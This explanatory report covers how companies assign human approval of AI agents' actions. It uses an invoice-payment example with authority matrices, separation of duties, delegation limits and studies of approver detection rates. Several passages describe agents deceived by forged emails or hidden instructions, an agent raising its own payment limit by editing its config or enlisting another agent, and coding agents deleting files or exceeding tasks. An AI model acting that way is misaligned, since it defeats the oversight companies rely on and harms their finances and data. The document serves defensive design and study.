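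*Recursive Governance* (2026) offers a scoring scheme for agents that addresses both kinds of disagreement. The scheme ties a ten-point impact scale to examples. An agent that only looks up information scores 1, one whose recommendations go to a person with consequential authority scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. The head of the business line assigns the score, and the chief risk officer must countersign it. The examples give scorers a common reference point, and the countersignature makes it harder for a manager to score a favourite project too low.

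Adding more classes doesn't necessarily help. Huang and Zhou (2026) note in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* that classes that are too coarse block safe actions, while classes that are too fine are a burden to maintain. If the invoice company made a separate class for every $1,000, it would mostly create more boundaries for people to dispute.

### Actions nobody classified

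No list covers everything an agent might do, especially if the agent can use a web browser. Suppose a supplier's website offers a 2% discount to customers who accept a one-year contract, and the invoice agent clicks "accept". The company has classes for payments and emails but none for agreeing to contracts, and the software may record only a click. IMDA mentions contracts as an example of actions that are hard to reverse because they create obligations.

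Huang and Zhou describe a way to handle such gaps. The software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person, so an unforeseen action waits for a decision. If the company had listed only the dangerous actions and allowed everything else, the click would have gone through. *AgentTrust* (2026) similarly has an "unknown" action type and can refer an action to a person or a second policy.

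This works only if the software recognises that an action is new. A rule that allows all clicks on suppliers' websites would let the agent accept the contract, so the safe list has to be narrow. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system with built-in human oversight, in which a language model judges each action in context. The model's instructions require approval for actions such as submitting a form or making a purchase, and whenever the model is unsure. Such a model could well recognise that "accept" creates a contract, which a rule about clicks can't. But it may also be wrong without being unsure, and then the instruction doesn't help.

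Sending every unknown action to a person could produce many requests in the first weeks. The company can reduce them by classifying recurring types of action, provided someone scores the risk of each type first. A clerk having approved ten unfamiliar clicks without trouble is not enough to put all clicks on the safe list.

### How to tell whether a classification works

Turan measures a classifier much as Anthropic measured auto mode, by the share of dangerous actions it misses and the share of safe actions it holds up. In his test of 125 coding actions, a classifier that combined fixed rules with a language model had to send nearly all the safe actions to a person in order to catch every dangerous one. He labelled the actions himself and chose hard cases, so the classifier would probably do better in everyday use. The test still shows why a company needs both rates, since a classifier can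 catch every dangerous action by sending everything to a person.

The invoice company probably has too few known frauds to measure the first rate precisely, but it can ask two people to classify the same 100 actions separately. If they often disagree, the definitions are too vague to apply consistently.

Mistakes in the lowest class are the hardest to find, because no person looks at those actions before they run. Audits like the ones at Dayos can find them, but slowly if harm is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 low-risk actions is harmful and a reviewer checks 100 at random every two weeks. Each audit has about a 10% chance of including a harmful action, and after a year there is still a 7% chance that the reviewer has seen none. The reviewer will find problems sooner by also checking cases chosen for a reason, such as payments made soon after a change of bank details.

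The company can learn little from past records about attacks that nobody has tried, so it also has to stage some. In a test copy of its systems, it can send the agent a forged change of bank details followed by a genuine invoice, or ask it to pay $80,000 in instalments of $400, and see whether the software stops the payments. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between claims that a company only asserts, claims it has tested in its own environment, and claims that an independent assessor has tested in that environment. Dayos and MSD have published no test results for their classifications, so outsiders have only the companies' assertions to rely on.

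## Which role should decide which action

A risk class determines whether a person must decide on an action, but not which person. Several people at the invoice company could plausibly approve a change to a supplier's bank details. The accounts clerk knows the supplier, the finance controller sets the payment rules, and the security officer knows how criminals forge emails. The employee who set the task has the weakest claim to decide, but many agents would ask him by default because he is at the keyboard.

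### Four tests for an approver

A good approver has authority over whatever the action affects, is competent to judge the action, is independent of the request, and is available in time.

Authority comes with a person's job. The budget holder may spend her own department's money but not another's. Competence depends on the question and often has little to do with rank. The managing director outranks the clerk but can't tell whether a supplier's new invoice layout is normal. Gaube and colleagues include both authority and relevant skills in "oversight capability", along with willingness to act, awareness of the situation and, where several people share the work, coordination.

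Independence means the approver neither made the request nor gains from it. Availability depends on the deadline. A controller who is on a plane until Saturday cannot decide on a payment due on Friday, even if she is well qualified.

The employee who set the task is usually available and often competent to judge the agent's actions, but whether he has the authority and independence to approve an action depends on what it affects. He is the right person to approve changes to a draft on his own computer, because a mistake would mostly hurt him. Someone else should approve an $80,000 payment, because the money belongs to the company and he requested the payment.

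The person who knows most about an action can also have the largest stake in it. For example, the budget holder knows better than anyone whether the goods arrived, but she may be in a hurry to have the supplier paid, which might lead her to approve a bad payment. She has little reason to block a good one, so a company can use her knowledge by letting her reject payments but not approve them.

### Separation of duties

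Independence has a long history in accounting and computer security as separation of duties, the rule that no person or agent may both start and authorise a sensitive transaction. David Clark and David Wilson brought the accounting version into computer security in their 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error than about keeping data secret. They described two main ways to prevent fraud and error, which are to separate duties and to let people change records only through approved procedures that keep the books consistent.

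Clark and Wilson give the example of a purchase. One person authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises the payment. If one person could do all four, he could order goods from a company that doesn't exist, record a delivery and pay himself. The books would balance, and only someone who looked for the goods in the warehouse would notice. When different people do the steps, the fraud requires a conspiracy. They accepted that separation fails against a conspiracy, but thought it had worked well in practice. They suggested choosing at random who performs a step, so that a dishonest employee can't be sure of having an accomplice.

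An agent can undo this separation without anyone intending it. The invoice agent already records invoices and prepares payments. If the company also lets it place orders and record deliveries to save time, one forged email could lead it through the whole purchase. The company should therefore have a person in the warehouse record each delivery, and treat the agent as a single party however many steps it performs.

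Computer security has a related principle called "separation of privilege", which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out the principle's relevance to computers in 1973. In a passage quoted in Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, they explain that different programs, organisations or individuals can hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the protected information. Deception matters for agents because an agent deceived by a fraudster can do as much damage as a dishonest employee.

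A company might require two keys for an action, giving one to the agent and the other to an automated reviewer. This helps only if the two fail for different reasons. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide to authorising agents written with the consultancy Capgemini, warns that many of a company's agents may share one underlying model, so that a single weakness affects all of them at once. If the same hidden instruction can deceive both the agent and its reviewer, the second key doesn't protect against it.

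### The authority matrix

The invoice company could allocate its decisions as follows. "Stop" here means that the person may suspend the agent.

| Action | Employee who set the task | Accounts clerk | Budget holder | Finance controller | Security officer | Agent owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an invoice to an order | Be informed | Override, stop | No part | No part | No part | Stop |
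| Emailing a supplier | Be informed | Approve or reject if the address is not on file; stop | No part | No part | Stop | Stop |
| Paying $400 | No part | Reject, stop | Be informed | Approve or reject exceptions; override | Stop | Stop |
| Paying $80,000 | Be informed | Stop | Reject | Approve or reject | Stop | Stop |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | No part | Approve or reject | No part | Override, but only to block | Be informed, stop | Stop |
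| Raising its own payment limit | No part | No part | No part | Be informed | Be informed, stop | Be informed, stop |

Small payments are exceptions if they exceed the caps or go to a supplier whose bank details changed in the past 30 days. Nobody can approve the last action, because the software always refuses it. This is how the four tests apply to the main decisions.

| Decision | Authority | Competence | Independence | Availability |
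|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk corrects a match | Keeps the invoice records | Handled invoices by hand | Did not set the task | Has until the agent pays |
| Clerk decides on an email to a new address | Handles correspondence about invoices | Knows the suppliers' usual contacts | Did not ask for the email | Can usually answer the same day |
| Clerk strikes out a small payment | May question any invoice | Recognises odd amounts and suppliers | Gains nothing if it goes out | Sees the list before five o'clock |
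| Controller decides on a small exception | Sets the payment rules | Can check the order and delivery | Did not approve the new bank details | Gets about one such request a day |
| Controller decides on $80,000 | Answers for the company's payments | Can check the order, delivery and account | Has no stake in the purchase | Gets about three such requests a day; needs a deputy |
| Clerk decides on new bank details | Maintains the supplier records | Can phone a contact she already knows | Cannot release the next large payment | Can leave the old details in place until she reaches the supplier |

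The clerk rather than the controller approves new bank details because the controller approves the large payments. If the controller decided both, one convincing forgery could lead her to accept the fraudster's account on Monday and pay $80,000 into it on Thursday. For the same reason, she can overrule the clerk to block a change to bank details, but not to force one through.

Under this allocation, the clerk reviews the daily list of $400 payments and could miss one to a false account because she approved the account herself. The controller therefore decides on payments made in the 30 days after an account change, which adds about one request per working day at the rate suggested earlier.

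The security officer could detect a forged email better than the clerk, but he does not approve changes to a supplier's bank details. His main evidence is technical, and a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's real mailbox can send a message that passes every technical check. A phone call to a known contact is a better test. The security officer still receives notice of each change so he can look for patterns, such as three suppliers changing banks in one week.

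The agent owner approves no actions in the matrix. The company probably judges the owner by how much work the agent completes, which gives the owner a reason to approve doubtful actions. Letting the owner stop the agent is less risky, because an owner who wants it to succeed will seldom stop it without cause.

More people can stop the agent than can approve its payments. Stopping it for an hour delays some invoices, whereas a wrong approval can lose the company $80,000, so the company can require less competence from the people who may stop it and give more weight to their availability. The clerk can suspend the agent when she sees something strange, without first finding someone senior. This becomes a problem if people stop the agent too readily. After a suspected fraud, the company should require someone other than the person who stopped the agent to agree before it restarts.

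A few people only receive information. The company should keep this group small, because a budget holder who gets a message about every match will soon stop reading messages about payments. The company tells the employee when the $80,000 has gone out because the supplier may ask him about it. It does not expect him to check the payment.

### The limits of delegation

As a rule of thumb, IMDA says users shouldn't be able to give an agent greater permissions than their own. IMDA also recommends that authorisations expire after a set time or session, that agents be unable to transfer them, and that each delegation be clearly recorded.

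A company can easily let employees exceed their own limits by accident, because an agent often has its own login. Suppose the company lets its invoice agent pay any supplier up to $1,000 a week without approval. An employee who may spend only $300 asks the agent to pay a $400 bill. If the software checks only the agent's permissions, the payment goes out and the employee has spent more than the company allows him. The software should apply the lower of the two limits, $300, and pass the request to someone who may spend more.

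The software has to identify whom the agent is acting for. IMDA recommends recording whether an agent acts on its own behalf or for a specific user. It acknowledges that current identity systems handle this poorly when one agent serves several people with different permissions, or when an agent creates other agents to help it. Until those systems improve, a company can run a separate instance of the agent for each group of users and give each instance that group's limits.

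The same rule applies between agents. The World Economic Forum calls authorisation in a chain of agents "non-additive", meaning that an agent called by another may do only what both have permission to do. A coordinating agent therefore can't give other agents authority it lacks.

Suppose one agent reads suppliers' emails but has no permission to pay, and another makes payments. If a forged email causes the reading agent to call the payment agent, the payment is blocked because the two can together do only what both have permission to do. A simpler system that checked only the payment agent's permissions would send the money. But legitimate payment requests sent the same way also fail, so the company would have to let the reading agent pass on only invoice data, and start the payment run from a schedule that the controller has authorised.

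The rule also doesn't limit how permissions combine. The clerk can delegate changes to bank details, and the controller can delegate payment releases below $10,000, because each has authority over what she delegates. The agent can then do both, which neither the clerk nor the controller could do alone. Someone therefore has to check all the agent's permissions together whenever anyone adds one, and refuse combinations that the company would not allow one employee to have.

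One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can tie an agent's authority to a named person. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the rules for expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs anything outside it.

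This arrangement meets most of the tests well. The director has authority over salaries, knows roughly what the total should be, and sets the ceiling before the agent proposes anything. The credential covers only one payroll cycle, so an old approval cannot authorise next month's transfer. The arrangement is weakest on independence, because a director who can both add an employee and set the ceiling could pay someone who doesn't exist. The case study describes no second signatory. Having a finance manager compare the ceiling with last month's total would remove much of that risk.

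### Who may change the matrix

An authority matrix protects the company only if the people and agents it restrains can't rewrite it. Saltzer and Schroeder explained the difficulty by asking whether a user called O'Hara could get access to a file. To answer that, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the list of people who have access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

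The invoice agent's payment limit is a simpler example of the same problem. Denying the agent permission to raise the limit isn't enough if it can edit the file that stores the limit or persuade another agent to do so. The agent also fails the four tests. It has no authority of its own, it makes the payments that the limit restricts, and it reads emails from people who would like the limit to be higher. Its competence doesn't change this, since even a very capable agent may have read a forged instruction.

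The employee who set the task can't raise the limit either. If he may spend only $2,000 himself, a limit of $50,000 would give the agent authority that he lacks. Even a senior manager with ample authority can't raise the limit for his own task, because he wants the task finished, and the limit matters most when it prevents that. Employees commonly raise the limit for one urgent invoice and forget to lower it again.

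Under Clark and Wilson's model, a person who decides which users may run a procedure must not be able to run it. Applied strictly, this rule would bar the controller from setting payment limits, because she releases payments. But she also knows best what the limits should be. The company can therefore require two people to make each change. The controller decides on the new limit, and the security officer, who can't release payments, enters it in the software.

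The split also needs a rule that no one should sign a change that increases their own authority. If the controller proposed giving herself the right to approve new bank details, for example, a director would sign in her place. Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of arrangement "hierarchical control", in which another authorisation governs each record of authorisation, forming a tree. At the invoice company, the directors are at the root of the tree.

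Lowering a limit can require fewer people than raising it. The controller, the security officer or the agent owner could each lower the daily total from $5,000 to $1,000 immediately, since the worst result is some late payments. Two people must act to raise it. A temporary increase should expire automatically. If the company needs a daily total of $8,000 for the last week of the year, the security officer can enter it with an end date so that nobody has to remember to restore the old figure in January.

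The World Economic Forum's playbook treats any expansion of an agent's scope, tools or authority as a controlled change that requires new evidence. An "accountable risk owner" approves the agent's first authority and every later increase. At the invoice company this would be the controller. Before agreeing to a higher payment cap, she might check how many of the last 500 small payments were wrong. The playbook also calls for the company to revoke an agent's access and reassign its tasks when the agent is retired. Otherwise an agent that nobody supervises could still have permission to make payments.

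### How published schemes divide the work

Several organisations have published schemes for dividing responsibility for an agent. Some come closer than others to naming a person for each action.

| Scheme | Roles | Reaches single actions? |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's four groups | Key decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams, users | No, it assigns general duties |
| PwC Singapore's four roles | Use case owner, technology risk team, development team, end users | Only for reviewing drafts |
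| Layers in Gaube and colleagues | Real-time, systemic and compliance overseers | Yes in the real-time layer, but without a list of actions |
| Authorisation profile from the World Economic Forum | Deployment owner, risk owner, supervisors and others | Yes, with a named approver for each consequential action |

IMDA's framework divides the work across an agent's life among several groups. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the escalation process. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and run simulated attacks. Users attend training, follow the rules and report problems. A company needs all of this, but it could fill every role and still not know who may release $80,000. The framework lists the actions that need approval separately, so the company has to decide which group approves which action.

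In a case IMDA describes, the professional services firm PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports. The use case owner confirms that the purpose is legitimate and that suitable human oversight exists. The technology risk team advises on controls and access. The firm's AI Factory builds and monitors the application, and manages changes to the model instead of leaving them to users. The end users, who are subject specialists, check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

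Letting the end user decide works for drafts because the person who asked for the text is often the best judge of it, and a bad draft does no harm until someone uses it. This arrangement would be risky for payments, since the end user at the invoice company is the employee in purchasing. PwC's separation between the people who use the system and the people who change it would work better for payments.

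Gaube and colleagues describe real-time, systemic and compliance layers of oversight. Overseers in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. Their hiring example shows how powers can differ between the layers. The hiring manager can ignore the system's score for one applicant and judge that applicant herself. A technician who watches the results for whole groups can stop the scoring, and so can the compliance officers. The manager reports problems to them but has no listed power to stop the system.

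In their air traffic control example, by contrast, the controllers and supervisors who use the software in real time can disable it if it malfunctions. The difference makes sense because a hiring manager can ignore a score for a day while she waits for the technician, but an air traffic controller may have only seconds to act. The invoice company is closer to the air traffic case when money is leaving its account, which supports giving the clerk a stop button.

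The authorisation profile from the World Economic Forum comes closest to an authority matrix. Each profile covers one agent in one workflow, so a company that used the same agent for invoices and travel bookings would need two. The profile sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For each consequential action, a register records why the action matters, whether it is reversible, and its checkpoint, approver and escalation path. The deployment owner and the risk owner must both approve the draft profile before the company builds the controls.

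The register would have exposed the missing decision at the invoice company, because the approver field for bank details would have been empty. But the form can't show who should fill that role. A company could enter the employee who set the task and have a complete profile that names the wrong approver. The playbook presents the profile as an early contribution that will need revision, and gives no results from companies that have used it. The profile is useful because it forces someone to make each choice, and the four tests can help them choose well.

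A completed form can also give two people the same job without saying how they share it. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their own template for the hiring example, they found that responsibility might diffuse between two formally designated overseers.

### Whether two approvers are better than one

Companies often require two people to approve their most dangerous actions, and Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires the same for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

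The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, set a modest standard for what counts as "separately". One of the two people can be the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match, but not whether the second examined the faces or relied on the first.

Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that merely adding a second person helps. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. An automated aid reported events and recommended actions, but it sometimes failed. The researchers counted how often participants missed an event because the aid didn't report it, and how often they followed a wrong recommendation that other instruments contradicted.

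The crews did no better than individuals on either kind of error. The researchers also varied the instructions, and found that training about automation bias reduced how often participants followed wrong recommendations, but not how often they missed events that the aid failed to report. The participants were students, not professional pilots, and crew members shared one task and one set of displays. The result therefore applies most directly to two people who look at the same screen together, such as a controller and a colleague who read the same approval request side by side.

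Hospitals provide evidence from real work, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a child. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors.

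The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. In 92.5% of these, the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the result of a calculation. Only 36 doses, or 1%, had an independent check. The rest had an incomplete check or none.

Required double-checks made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Nearly all the checks were primed, so this is evidence against primed checks. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independent checks work.

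The nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these than for doses without a second check. Nurses may check more carefully when they choose to double-check, perhaps because something about the dose worries them. But they may have chosen to do so when they had more time, which would reduce errors anyway. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations.

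A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, double-checking the invoice company's three large payments would take about 19 minutes a day, which the company can easily spare. Double-checking all 50 of its daily payments would take more than five hours and would probably become routine.

The 4% miss rate calculated earlier for two approvers who each miss 20% of bad payments holds only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose the second approver sees the controller's approval first, assumes that she has checked everything, and catches only one in ten of the bad payments she missed. Together they miss 18%, compared with 20% for the controller alone. The controller may also read less carefully because she knows that someone will check after her.

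Two approvers are more likely to help if they work from different evidence. For an $80,000 payment to a new account, the clerk could phone the supplier and type in the account number she hears, without seeing the one on the invoice. The controller would check the order and delivery without seeing the clerk's result. The software would compare the clerk's number with the one on the invoice and hold the payment if they differed. Neither person has to doubt a colleague, and the check catches a false account even if both would have believed the email.

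The matrix already works partly this way. The clerk judges the account, the controller judges the payment, and the budget holder can block the payment if the goods never came. This is probably better than asking two finance managers to read the same request. But it doesn't provide two checks on each question. If the clerk phones a number the fraudster supplied, the controller's review of the order won't reveal the mistake.

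### When one person holds several roles

A company of 200 people may have to combine some of the six roles, and the matrix shows which combinations are dangerous. The employee who set the task can also be the budget holder, because neither role can release a payment. The clerk and the controller must be different people, because one person with both roles could approve a new bank account and pay into it. The controller and the security officer must also be different people, because one person with both roles could raise the payment limit alone. Any of these people could be the agent owner, but the controller is a poor choice if the company judges the owner by how many invoices the agent clears.

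Absences can combine roles without anyone planning it. If the clerk covers for the controller during a two-week holiday, she holds both roles for that time. A deputy therefore has to pass the same tests as the person they replace. A director with no stake in the purchase would be a better deputy than the clerk.

Two partners in a very small firm can still separate their duties if the rule applies to each transaction instead of each job. Either partner may start or approve payments, but neither may approve a payment they started. Computer scientists call this dynamic separation of duty. Nash and Poland describe such a policy in commercial use and report that software can enforce it efficiently, although the standard US government criteria for secure systems at the time did not provide for it. They also describe a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties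 sensibly but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules, so a small firm can have useful separation without following those rules in every detail.

When an agent handles payments, the software has to correctly record who started each one. If one partner asks the agent to clear the week's invoices, that partner has started every payment in the batch, and the other must approve the large ones. If the software recorded the agent as the one who started them, the first partner could approve his own requests.

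A sole trader holds every role. She has complete authority and probably knows her suppliers well, but she can't review her own requests independently, and nobody else can make decisions when she is ill. Asking her to approve the same payment as "owner" and again as "controller" doesn't add an independent check. A published scheme that requires two signatures helps her only if someone else provides the second.

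She can still give the second key to an outside organisation, which separation of privilege explicitly allows. Her bank could refuse transfers above $1,000 a day from the account the agent uses, and let only her change that limit, by phone or in person. Her accountant could confirm new payees and compare the month's payments with the invoices. Both would have to know enough to notice a problem, and the accountant would charge for the time.

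If she has no one to ask, she can make the decision twice, some time apart. The software could hold any payment to a new account for 24 hours and then ask her again, showing the invoice but not her earlier answer. This may help if she approved the first request in a hurry, but it won't correct a mistaken belief about the supplier, because she has the same knowledge both times. A low spending limit that the agent can't change is safer for her than a second approval. She could keep $2,000 in the agent's account and make the large payments herself.

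## Whether people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them

The authority matrix assigns a suitable person to review every $80,000 payment, but this protects the company only if she refuses the harmful ones. To judge how well she does this, the company needs to know both her detection rate, which is the share of harmful requests she refuses, and her wrongful refusal rate, which is the share of good requests she refuses.

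### People supervising a web agent

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how people supervise a web agent on pages designed to manipulate visitors. They built 16 pages with one trick each, such as a consent box that is already ticked or a false claim that an offer is about to end. Twenty-two people each did tasks on eight of the pages themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. When supervising, they watched recordings of the agent. Letting a recording play on counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

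Tang and colleagues report that supervision improved results in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in four of those, everybody avoided the trick whether supervising or working alone. By their figures, supervisors did better than people working alone in ten tasks and worse in two. Each figure comes from only about 11 people. Still, some gains were large. For example, 80% of supervisors avoided the ticked box, compared with 33% of people working alone.

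Much of the improvement came from caution. Participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided tricks they had not noticed. Every page contained a trick, so the study can't show how often the same caution would have stopped harmless tasks.

Supervisors also paid attention to less of the page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone, and several looked only at the item the agent had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A finance controller could make the same mistake by checking only the invoice in front of her and not last week's invoice for the same goods.

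Supervisors did worst on the pages where the agent was most likely to ask for help. When the researchers ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to consult the user on the other five. On those five pages, supervisors avoided the trick about 54% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for people working alone. A person may well give the wrong answer even when an agent asks at the right moment.

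### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from ordinary use. It covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had deleted, overwritten or leaked files, or had a flaw that could cause them to do so. Most came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

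The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, so in most cases there was no request for the user to misjudge. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some reports count in both groups). Zhong and colleagues think users switch off the prompts to get any work done, because a session can produce hundreds of them.

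Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these reports, because a programmer who refuses a dangerous command has little reason to write about it, and the reports don't show how many commands people approved without trouble. They do suggest that people notice damage more easily than they recognize a dangerous command before it runs. In 83% of the reports that made clear when the user discovered the harm, the user noticed it immediately. But in 40% of the reports with a known outcome, some or all of the data was permanently lost. The 83% figure is probably too high, because users who never notice a missing file don't report it.

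### Experiments that count bad approvals

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent, half of them harmful. The 20 people who saw an ordinary prompt, with only a short description of the action, approved 55% of the harmful requests and refused 8% of the harmless ones. Another 20, who saw the best of the study's four displays, approved only 24% of the harmful requests but refused 14% of the harmless ones.

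Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action let through 40% of the actions that went too far and refused about 6% of the actions the task required.

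The approval rate averaged 40% but varied widely between actions. Of the 34 participants, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% to 35% approved each of the other six actions, which included reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. For example, the user never asked for travel insurance, but a participant offered it for $12 may have wanted it. The controller's task is clearer in this respect, since nobody at the company wants to pay a forged invoice.

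Anthropic's paid testers, who met one planted dangerous command during a coding session, did much worse.

| Reviewers | Harmful requests among those they saw | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 14% |
| 20 volunteers with an ordinary prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| 34 people who approved every action (Yan) | 7 of 18 | 60% |
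| 20 volunteers with the best display (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 of 12 | 76% |

These results vary too much to give a general detection rate. The lowest comes from the setting closest to real work, where a single bad request interrupted people who were busy with something else. In the other two studies, reviewing was the whole task and bad requests were common. A company that hasn't tested its approvers should probably expect them to catch fewer than 60% of bad requests. A financial controller might do better, because unlike the people in these experiments, she knows her suppliers and is accountable for the money.

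Whether people catch an error also depends on what kind it is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and were still confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it. A forged invoice is more like a hidden defect, because the supplier's name, the goods and the total can all be right while the account number is wrong.

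People who work closely with an agent can still miss such errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm gave three jobs to a web agent they could watch and correct. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

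### What a 93% acceptance rate means

Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. That rate could result from people approving requests without reading them or from very good review. If 5% of requests deserve refusal, someone who judges every request correctly accepts 95%.

Reviewers with the same approval rate can differ widely in how many harmful actions they catch. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful. One reviewer rejects all 50 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones. Another rejects 70 harmless requests and approves all 50 harmful ones. Both approve 93% of the requests, but the first reviewer's detection rate is 100% and the second's is zero.

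The figure is even less informative when an agent rarely proposes anything harmful. If one in 1,000 large payments is bad and the controller gets three requests each working day, she should refuse about one every 16 months. Approving every request for a year would be normal.

Approval fatigue may well affect many Claude Code users. Better evidence for it comes from the testers who approved most of the planted commands, and from the users in the reports of damaged files who had switched the approval prompts off.

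### Fatigue and rarity

A reviewer can miss a bad request because she has too many requests to review, or because bad ones are so rare that she has stopped expecting them. These problems often occur together, but they have different remedies. The clerk who gets sixty requests in an afternoon has both problems, while the controller who gets three a day has only the second.

Older research on visual search supports the concern about rarity. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a target more often when it seldom appears. Someone who has looked at many images without finding anything tends to give up sooner on the next one. Reading a payment request is a different task, but a controller who has approved 900 good payments in a row has similar reason to expect the next one to be fine.

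Hospitals have a similar problem with volume. Clinical software interrupts doctors with alerts, and Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became less likely to act on reminders as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. A doctor who dismisses a warning, like a clerk who approves a payment, is choosing to carry on, which is usually right and so easily becomes a habit. However, a doctor may dismiss a repeated alert because she has already considered it, rather than because of fatigue.

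People don't always read more carefully when they get fewer requests. Yan compared participants who were asked about all 18 actions with two other groups. In one, a model allowed eight of the actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the task. In the other, participants first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and then answered about 11 requests on average. When asked about an action that exceeded the task, participants who answered all 18 requests approved 40% of the time, compared with 46% for those whose requests were filtered by the model and 67% for those who wrote rules.

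This is weak evidence against fatigue, because the session took about 11 minutes. The comparison with the rule-writers is also imperfect, since they reviewed only actions that their own rules had sent them. But it shows that a company can reduce requests without improving decisions on the rest. Perhaps people assume that a request is safer once it has passed a model or a rule.

The experiments described here asked each person for at most 18 decisions, so they can't measure how an approver's detection rate changes over several hours. Researchers who include fatigue in their calculations have had to assume its effect.

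### A simulation in which more review does harm

Turan's June 2026 simulation is one such calculation. Software scores 125 coding actions for risk, allows those below a threshold, and sends the rest to a reviewer simulated by a formula. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a set capacity. Each further request lowers its detection rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the rate falls to 50% at the 50th request and 20% at the 65th.

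Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions the software should send for review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when the software sends some actions for review but not too many. If it sends too few, it allows dangerous ones itself, and if it sends too many, the harmless requests tire the reviewer, who later lets dangerous ones through. A reviewer with more capacity can usefully review a larger share.

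The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. If the formula kept the detection rate constant, the reviewer would do best by seeing everything. The study had no human reviewers, and it used AI personas only to measure disagreement about which actions were risky. The percentages also don't apply to other settings. Turan labeled two thirds of the actions dangerous, so it is unsurprising that the best policy sent about two thirds for review. At a company where one payment in 1,000 is bad, the safest share to review would probably be far smaller.

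A second simulation, in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), compared several approval policies and found that their ranking changed with the assumptions about fatigue. The paper concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are important, which is more cautious than Turan's conclusion and probably more useful.

### When a review is worth its cost

A company can estimate which requests matter by comparing the loss a review prevents with what the review costs. On average, a review pays for itself when

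p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × f × D

The left side is the average loss the review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the average cost of holding up good actions by mistake. The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
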